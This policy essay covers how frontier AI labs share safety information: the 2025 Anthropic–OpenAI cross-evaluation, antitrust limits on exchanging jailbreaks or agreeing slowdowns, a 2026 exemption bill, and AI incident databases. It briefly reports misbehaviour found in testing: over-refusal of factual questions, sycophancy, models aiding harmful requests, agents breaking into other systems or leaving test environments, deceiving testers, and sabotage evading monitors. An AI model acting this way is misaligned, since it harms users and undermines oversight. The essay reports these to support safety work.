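In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) covers OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models.

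The testers used models that were already on sale, through the interface outside developers use. Each company switched off some filters around its models that would have interfered with the tests. The companies wanted to learn what the models would try to do in difficult simulated situations, not how often such situations arise. They showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

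Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor, a version of its Claude model that played the users and made up the settings. The auditor tried to draw out bad behavior in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model had produced them, and researchers read some of the transcripts. OpenAI used tests it had built for its own models. In one, it hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it.

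| Tester | Models tested | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | o3 did as well as Claude or better on most tests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks |
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Both were good at keeping secrets and at following their instructions when a user pushed against them | Both resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 percent of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

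Anthropic also found that every model except o3, including its own, was sycophantic to some degree, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Some models endorsed a simulated user's delusions after first suggesting that the user seek help.

The scores don't reliably show which company's models were safer. Anthropic had designed its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with its unfamiliar tool-use format in about 6 percent of transcripts. The software also couldn't preserve the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have made them less capable. Claude, in turn, had an advantage on some of OpenAI's prompts, which OpenAI had collected by finding ones that fooled its own models. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes on some jailbreak tests, and once OpenAI accounted for them, Claude did about as well as o3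 on one of the tests. Both companies warned against exact comparisons. The results are better evidence that a model can behave in a certain way than of how often it does.

Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its tests. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and that some of the stranger scenarios were a useful check. Neither company named a fix it made because of the exercise. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it released that model in early August, only weeks after the testing, so most of that work must have started earlier.

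The testers had less access than nuclear operators get when they inspect one another's plants. They saw the other company's finished models, but not how it had trained them. That probably made the exercise possible, because neither lab had to reveal its most valuable secrets, but it also limited what the testers could learn. They could show that GPT-4.1 gave dangerous advice, for example, but only OpenAI could work out which part of the model's training was responsible.

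The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they are hard to organize and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers with less effort, and Anthropic has released several, including one that measures whether a model can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. Labs can also pay an outsider to build a test for all of them. A research fund supported by the FMF's four founders and several philanthropies financed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that tests whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams at any lab can use it without disclosing anything to a competitor.

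The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight, which may be a more lasting arrangement. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the body agreed on a common format for safety tests, labs could run one another's tests without the software problems that made the 2025 results hard to compare.

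## Antitrust law: what competing labs may tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's caution about distillation stems from Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since every contract restrains somebody, a literal reading would ban almost any business deal, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A company violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act only if it makes an agreement with a separate company. A lab that decides on its own to withhold a model it thinks is dangerous does not violate Section 1, even if competitors then decide to do the same. But the agreement does not have to be written, and a court can infer one from what the companies did and what they told one another. This is why lawyers worry about engineers at rival labs exchanging messages.

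### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se". The main ones are agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Companies cannot defend these agreements by arguing that the price was fair or the cause was good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason. The Supreme Court described the usual steps in a 2018 case about American Express:

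1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality.
2. If she does, the companies must show that the agreement also has benefits for competition.
3. If they do, she must show that they could have achieved those benefits with less harm.

A customer who sued two labs for exchanging jailbreaks would probably fail to show harm to competition, because it is hard to see how the exchange would make either model worse or more expensive. If she did show harm, the labs could answer that the exchange had made both products more secure.

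Safety is a weaker defense than it sounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Labs can still argue that an exchange gives customers better products, but they can't expect to win by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous.

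Exchanging information can be illegal even if nobody agrees on a price. In a 1969 case, makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, what they had last charged particular customers. The Supreme Court found that this kept prices stable in a market with few large sellers, and ruled against them. In 1978 it explained that such exchanges are not illegal in themselves, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. An exchange is riskiest when a few companies dominate the market and the information is recent, specific, secret and about prices, costs or plans. A few companies dominate frontier AI, so their legal risk depends heavily on what information they share.

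In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, as well as agreements. The agreements it bans include those that limit technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves enough competition. A single exchange of sensitive plans may be enough for a violation, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. An American exemption would not protect labs that also sell in Europe from this rule.

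### Four messages, from safe to dangerous

Suppose an employee at one lab wants to send a message to a competitor.

| Message | Commercially sensitive content | Likely treatment under US law | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and its fix | Almost none | Rule of reason, with little sign of harm | Low |
| An analysis of an incident | Perhaps training methods, unreleased abilities or changes of schedule | Rule of reason, depending on the details | Low if the lab edits it carefully, otherwise moderate |
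| A planned release date | A plan for competing | Rule of reason, but also evidence of a possible secret agreement | High |
| An agreement to delay a release | A joint limit on output | Possibly illegal in itself | Very high |

A legal analysis published by Mondaq makes much the same distinction. It groups information about vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques with the technical warnings that the 2014 cybersecurity statement approved, and treats discussions of release timing, model capabilities and training investment as closer to what antitrust law prohibits.

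Sharing the jailbreak stays safe under antitrust law only if each lab decides for itself how to respond. If the two labs also promised not to release a model until both had installed the fix, they would be sending the fourth message as well as the first. According to the analysis, companies should also consider whom a collaboration excludes. If customers began to demand protection that only members of a closed group could provide, a startup outside the group might have grounds to complain.

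An incident analysis needs more editing than a description of a jailbreak before a lab shares it with competitors, because it can reveal product timing. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. If OpenAI had privately told other labs how long it expected the pause to last, it would in effect have told them when to expect a competing product. Those labs could learn how the agents got out without knowing about the pause, so a lawyer can delete such an estimate without removing the technical details.

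A release date has little safety value by itself. Suppose two labs plan to launch in March, and one learns privately that the other has slipped to June. The first lab can then delay its own launch or charge more until June. It might spend the extra time on safety tests, but its customers would still wait longer for a better model. A date that a lab has already announced raises much less concern, because everyone can use it.

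The Justice Department has sued companies before over an alleged agreement to delay. In the 1950s the big American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls, and in 1969 the department accused them of using the arrangement to hold back cleaner cars. They settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. If every company gets every improvement, none gains an advantage by being first, so all of them may do less to improve. The labs' jailbreak exchange could weaken competition on safety in the same way, although the benefit of faster repairs seems likely to outweigh that harm.

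How dangerous a delay is legally depends on its design. Felstead ranks several versions of a scheme in which labs pause when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market.
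- If the labs sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court might treat it as a plain limit on output and find it illegal in itself.

A pause works better if the labs commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, but each of these is also evidence of an agreement. A 1984 Supreme Court case about college football broadcasts offers them some hope. The Court judged a limit on output under the rule of reason because competing teams need some common rules to produce a sport. Labs could argue that AI is also unusual, but each can produce a model without the others' cooperation.

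### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Subscribers have already sued the labs over the fourth kind of message. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (the company that signed the codes as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

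*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. As earlier evidence, the plaintiffs cite a July statement, signed by senior employees at several labs, that acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (complaint quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This argument closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

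The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to prove an agreement. It is suspicious if four executives publicly endorse an idea and then act on it together, but an endorsement is not necessarily a commitment. Amodei had asked the government to enable discussions between the labs, which suggests he thought they had yet to settle the details. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for something, and both his essay and the July statement were partly requests to the government. To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the companies slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result.

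The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to split off the claims against it and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both efforts (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On November 16, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case. That ruling does not decide whether the four companies broke the law.

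The suit concerns a slowdown, so a victory for the plaintiffs would not make it illegal to share jailbreaks. The suit could still make labs more careful about sharing them, because their lawyers now have an actual case to consider when deciding whether engineers at two labs should have a regular call. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and may search harmless safety messages for signs that the companies discussed their schedules.

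### What a small risk can cost

Private antitrust suits are expensive to lose because courts triple the damages. Suppose two labs have 10 million subscribers in total, each paying $240 a year, and a court finds that an agreement between the labs reduced the value of a year's service by 5 percent. The subscribers lost $120 million, so the labs owe $360 million. The plaintiffs can collect all of it from either lab, which has no right to make the other contribute.

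If a lab's lawyers put the chance of this $360 million outcome at 1 percent, the expected cost is $3.6 million, excluding legal fees. Warning a competitor about a jailbreak brings the lab little direct benefit to offset that. But 1 percent is surely much too high for a message containing only a jailbreak and its fix. At one in 100,000, the expected cost is $3,600, which even a modest benefit would justify. Lawyers have few decided cases from which to estimate the true probability, and they have reason to be cautious, because a company may blame them for a disaster but won't thank them for allowing a useful message.

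### Ways to get an answer in advance

A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business review by describing what it plans to do. The department then states in a letter whether it currently intends to sue. Companies can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion in much the same way. Schnabel and Crane object that both procedures often take months, which is too slow when a lab has just discovered a dangerous jailbreak.

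The delay is a less serious objection for a permanent exchange. The department's 2000 letter to the Electric Power Research Institute covered a whole plan, so members did not need a new letter for every warning. The FMF could submit rules for what engineers may send and what lawyers must remove, and would have to wait only once. The letters have other drawbacks. The department usually publishes the request and its reply, though it can withhold trade secrets. It can also change its mind, and its letter doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

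Congress has offered some protection for joint research since 1984, in what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss. In the example above, the labs would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it could apply to a written agreement like the FMF's. To qualify for the limit on damages, the companies must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing.

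This law is poorly suited to informal conversations between engineers, since there may be no contract to notify anyone about. It also expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to permit pauses that are tied to particular risks, open to review and limited in time.

Companies also had general guidance until December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. Felstead reports that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

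The loss of the guidelines makes lawyers less confident, but the guidelines would not have solved the labs' problem. Their main safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of a market, and the six members of the FMF surely hold more than that. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has proposed a limit of 25 percent for research collaborations, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, which would probably exclude them too. New guidance would help frontier labs more if it listed the kinds of information that labs of any size could exchange.

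The two agencies took comments on new guidelines from February to May 2026. Several commenters, including the research organization RAND, asked the agencies to address AI safety. In September, Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, indicated that the department was considering guidance on the subject. Antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance in mid-November.

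Informal assurances from officials protect companies less than they may expect. In a 1940 case, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity even if federal employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it. The same reasoning applies to the meetings that the White House Accord promises, and to any waiver that rests only on an official's word. Congress can allow exceptions. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, companies have a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and the attorney general approves. The government used that power during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. The procedure might suit AI labs in an emergency, but it is too formal for everyday warnings.

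### Does the law need to change?

Felstead accepts, as do Schnabel and Crane, that much safety collaboration is probably legal already, but they worry that companies avoid it anyway. Schnabel and Crane write that employees of leading labs, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not collaborating more. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization they cite, predicted in 2024 that without a safe harbor or guidance, cautious company lawyers would allow hardly any communication between ordinary employees at different labs. Startups are in an even worse position because they have less money for lawyers.

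Schnabel and Crane also think some useful cooperation is not clearly legal. Suppose three labs have similar new models with strong hacking abilities, and each wants to give the government 90 days to test its model before release. A lab that does this alone may lose customers to the other two. An agreement among the three would solve that problem but might be illegal.

Current and former officials have mostly opposed an exemption. Ferguson said in September, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the two together to keep out smaller ones. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and make no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that AI companies can sell safe products without coordinating, and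 that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

Companies have used safety rules to block competitors before. In 1980, steel companies that sold pipes for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of an American fire safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic pipes. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Smaller technology firms have also questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

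Some kinds of cooperation are much more likely than others to create barriers for smaller firms. Google could easily afford a common safety test that costs $20 million to run, but the test could ruin a startup if customers insisted on it. That is a reason to watch the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create. A jailbreak warning creates no such barrier and would help a startup that received it. If only the leading labs slowed down, that might even help smaller rivals catch up.

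Khan's point is strongest as an argument against a slowdown, because the threat of being sued over a dangerous product gives each lab its own reason to take care. That threat doesn't help when the danger was discovered elsewhere and the lab doesn't know about it.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating sharing warnings and coordinating slowdowns as one issue. Most of the officials' remarks came within ten days of Amodei's essay. He had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Kanter can reject the broad exemption while agreeing with Schnabel and Crane that two labs may exchange jailbreaks. He disagrees with them about whether a company's lawyers will believe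 such exchanges are legal without a statute.

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but thought that guidance or prompt review letters would help. The Chamber did not name them or publish a count of their answers, so this is only a rough indication of professional opinion. Their position seems right for warnings, where the law is already favorable and companies mainly need reassurance. Guidance from two federal agencies would help much less with agreements to delay, because it could not protect them from private lawsuits.

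### An obstacle or an excuse

Antitrust law also gives labs a convenient excuse for not sharing information, because citing legal advice sounds more responsible than admitting a wish to hide mistakes.

The best evidence that the obstacle is real comes from distillation. The labs have few of the usual motives for silence about it, but according to Meserole they still avoided discussing countermeasures because of antitrust law. Officials had given them some reason to worry. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the labs' cooperation against copying but said his division monitored such matters. He also said he was open to new approaches, though a nervous lawyer would probably give more weight to the remark about monitoring.

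Existing antitrust law has not, however, stopped competitors from sharing jailbreaks. Six firms have exchanged them since 2025, after about a year of legal work that was a real burden but is now behind them. Antitrust law also doesn't explain why these firms don't publish the totals, and doing so might even reassure regulators.

A lab can publish an incident analysis, and since it would be acting alone, Section 1 would rarely be a concern. Publishing is often a bad idea for jailbreaks, which attackers could use, but many accounts of accidents contain nothing so dangerous once the lab has removed the technical details. A lab that neither publishes such an analysis nor sends it privately to competitors is probably less worried about antitrust law than about embarrassment, lawsuits over the accident itself or trade secrets.

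Felstead suggests that antitrust concerns may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic included only models already on sale when they tested each other's models in 2025. That could be part of the reason, but both companies also had obvious commercial reasons not to show a competitor their next product.

OpenAI has weakened the case for waiting for an antitrust exemption. Responding to Amodei's request for a waiver, Altman welcomed a federal framework for AI safety but said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new law to begin the work, Huamani reports. This doesn't mean that OpenAI considers every kind of coordination legal, and his remark would be very useful to the plaintiffs if the company later acted with others to slow development. But OpenAI would now find it difficult to argue that antitrust law prevents it from telling a competitor about a jailbreak.

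Woodward also said that anyone at a frontier lab who had a concern would get a meeting with the Justice Department. A meeting offers no legal protection by itself, but it could lead to a review letter. There is no public sign that a lab has requested one for a safety exchange. If the labs leave the offer unused for long, it will become harder to believe that legal uncertainty is keeping them from sharing.

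On present evidence, antitrust law is a serious barrier to joint delays and a moderate one to joint action against distillation. It seems to be a minor barrier to sharing jailbreaks and accident reports.

### The bill before Congress

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would change the law for all of these. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. Schnabel and Crane make the fullest public case for the bill. They had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

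The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers six risks. The risks in the table come from the bill, and the examples are illustrations.

| Covered risk | What a lab might share |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Signs that a group of accounts is copying a model |
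| AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | A jailbreak that produces instructions for altering a virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | A warning that an agent can shut down equipment at a power plant |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off | An analysis of how an agent left its test environment |
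| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A finding that a model can design its own successor's training |
| Someone gains unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits one of the four countries | Malicious material hidden in widely used training data |

The fourth risk would cover failures that the 2015 Act probably doesn't, such as a model deceiving its testers. The list leaves out many ordinary failures, such as a model encouraging a user's delusions, but labs could continue to discuss those under existing law, where the antitrust risk is already low.

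The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, or that agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce one. For a delay, they would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need permission. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay. It requires the government to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn that several labs had agreed to hold back their models.

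The bill's sponsors added several limits. A company that received information could use it only for security and would need internal controls against other uses. The protection for sharing wouldn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging price and cost information. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a collaboration that failed the bill's conditions or was likely to make the covered risks worse overall.

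A company sued for collaborating would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows no more than an insubstantial part of the action to serve any other purpose. This would be easy to show for sharing information about a jailbreak. It would be harder for an agreed delay if one of the labs was behind schedule and wanted the extra time, because the plaintiffs might find emails revealing that motive.

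The burden of proof also makes the bill weaker than the 2015 Act, which requires courts to dismiss qualifying lawsuits promptly. Under the new bill, a lab would be more likely to win a suit, but it might have to litigate for years before a judge accepted its defense. Congress could reasonably offer the stronger protection for ordinary warnings and keep the heavier burden for delays, where the danger of abuse is greater. The bill does go further than agency guidance in one important respect, because its definition of antitrust laws includes state laws.

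Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in a release from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". That may be the best argument for protecting warnings, because passing the bill would show whether antitrust fears had been holding labs back. If labs didn't share more afterward, Congress would know to look at their other reasons for staying silent, and would have lost little by removing this one.

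Supporters have also tried to pass the measure as part of a larger bill. In June, Latta proposed similar language in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). That version would have required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department about a delay, and let either agency seek an injunction. Earlier in the year, before later negotiations, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

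As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not enacted the exemption. The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*, and there is no public sign that the committee has acted on it. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version. Congress is still negotiating the defense bill, and it is unclear whether the final text will include an exemption for AI.

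Both versions of the standalone bill will expire when the present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Whitesides can still promote the idea through a new House caucus on AI safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that he is one of its three leaders and that it plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress when AI systems fail.

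## Public incident databases: what they record and what firms add to them

Researchers and volunteers began building public records of AI failures years before the frontier labs agreed on what they could tell one another. They worked from newspaper articles, which they could collect without the labs' help or an antitrust exemption. The largest records now hold thousands of entries, but AI companies have contributed very little to them.

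### From news story to database entry

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID) with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that he modeled it on aviation's public accident records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) names a second model, the CVE program, which gives each known software vulnerability a public number. The AIID has collected reports since 2018, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it with support from UL, the product-testing organization.

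Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, even anonymously, and most people submit news articles. The database lists only two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton with 3,336 submitted reports. That is about 57 percent of the 5,866 submissions counted in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what one person has time to find.

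The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The editors check that a public source supports the essential facts, but they do not investigate whether the allegation is true. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the procedure in their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. One of their examples is an emergency motion containing AI-generated errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. If someone submitted an article about the motion, an editor following the guide would take these steps:

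1. Search for an existing entry. If there is one, the article becomes another report under the same number, and so does any later news of a sanction or an apology.
2. Save the full text of the source. For a new entry, the editor would prefer a readable public document, such as the court filing, to an article behind a paywall.
3. Decide whether the event qualifies. These errors do, because the firm filed them with a court. If a lawyer had caught them in a private draft, there would normally be no incident.
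4. Date the entry to the day of the filing, and write a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters.
5. Tag the firm as the "deployer" of the AI system, and the court and the parties to the case as those harmed. The editor also adds broader classes such as "law firms", so that researchers can find similar cases.
6. Name the AI system and its developer only if a source identifies them. The editor may not guess.

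Outside groups have also written schemes for classifying the entries by features such as the type of harm and how independently the system acted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that these classifications are optional. It describes a newer registry that requires details of how an AI agent failed.

An entry based on news reports helps readers identify an incident and find coverage of it. It may help a law firm see that courts notice invented citations, but an engineer would want to know which model wrote them, what the lawyers had asked it to do and why nobody checked the result. News reports seldom include these details.

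The AI Incident Database (AIID) had about 250 incidents before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews. By the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1618, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries in the previous three months. Many recent entries have little to do with the labs' own mistakes. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports an analysis in which 179 of the 346 incidents the database recorded for 2025 involved deepfakes (faked voices or images of real people).

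### What companies have added

Since early 2023, the AIID has invited companies to attach an official response to an incident. The AIID's *Introducing AI Incident Responses* presents these responses as a way to fill the "gap in self-reporting". A good response would answer roughly the questions a competitor would have. According to the AIID's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, it explains what happened, why, and what the company has done to repair the harm and prevent a repeat.

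Companies have hardly used the form. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents, and editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 of those incidents, as responses. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others mostly recorded how victims, parents or legislators had reacted, or what a company's spokesperson had told a journalist who asked.

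Even those five are weak evidence that companies use the database. One is Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another is a report by the robot maker Knightscope, whose security robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. Both events took place in 2016, before the AIID existed, so the companies were not writing for it. Knightscope apologized and described the robot's sensors and its previous 25,000 miles without a reported incident, but gave few details about preventing another collision. Richards and colleagues found the same gap in all the official responses, in which companies promised to learn but did not explain what they had learned.

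The guide's definition of "response" now includes actions by regulators, courts and insurers as well as companies. This makes the database more useful for following what happened after an incident. But a count of responses will not show how much companies have contributed, so anyone who wants to know that will have to read them.

### A larger monitor and a more private one

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in 2023. The monitor relies on software instead of contributors. A news platform supplies groups of articles, each about a single event, and a language model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news.

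This method produces far more entries. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the spring of 2026, and by mid-November the OECD listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards combined, almost a third more. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth probably reflects more coverage of AI in general.

The extra volume comes with more errors. If newspapers return to an event more than four days later, the software may count it as a new one. The software also accepts very weak evidence. One entry concerns a claim that a company had replaced most of its software developers with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The AI-written explanation on the OECD site describes the information as "unverified and anonymous" but classifies the event as an incident because the story links the model to job losses.

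MITRE, the non-profit that holds the airlines' pooled safety data, runs an AI Incident Sharing scheme closer to the aviation model. Organizations submit incidents under a promise of protection, and MITRE returns de-identified data to them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems for *FLARE-AI* and found that MITRE's form was the longest, with 53 fields against 19 for the AIID's. The form therefore has room for technical detail that news stories leave out. But MITRE does not publish the reports, so outsiders can't count how many came from AI labs, just as they can't count the jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members exchange.

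| | AIID | OECD monitor | MITRE's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Public contributors, above all one editor | Software that collects news articles | Organizations, in confidence |
| What is checked | Editors confirm that a source supports the entry | A language model decides whether the story fits the definition | Not visible to outsiders |
| What the public can see | Entries and their sources | Entries and summaries of the news | No submitted reports |
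| What AI firms have supplied | Five official responses across 962 incidents by March 2025 | Only what they tell the press | Unknown |

### When an outsider finds the flaw

People outside the labs also find weaknesses before anyone is harmed. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* says they usually either email the developer privately, and may never hear of the flaw again, or post it on social media. Neither reliably warns other labs whose models have the same weakness.

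In March 2025, 34 researchers, lawyers and security experts proposed a better process for reporting flaws in AI systems, which Longpre and Appel summarize in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would use a standard report that explains how to reproduce the flaw. Labs would promise not to sue people who followed the labs' testing rules, since terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" can deter honest researchers. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected company and publish it only after giving the companies time to fix the flaw.

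FLARE-AI, which some of the same researchers released on July 1, 2026, turns part of this proposal into software. They consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum. The reporting form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, and nobody has to fill in more than 30.

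Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt that defeats the safeguards of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. To report it through the three companies' own security forms, she would have to complete at least 17 required fields, plus 13 more if she also told the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps software companies coordinate repairs. With FLARE-AI, she writes one report, and the software suggests recipients and produces a file that their computers can read. By default, the software keeps no copy of the report. According to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts at the center will review the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the other developers and vendors affected.

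This design avoids several obstacles to sharing between labs. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Here the researcher warns the second lab directly, so the warning doesn't depend on the first lab's goodwill. Antitrust law should also matter much less, because the sender is not a competitor and the labs don't have to agree on anything. The main drawback is that a jailbreak is more likely to leak. Outsiders also see only what a finished model does, so they cannot report near misses inside a lab.

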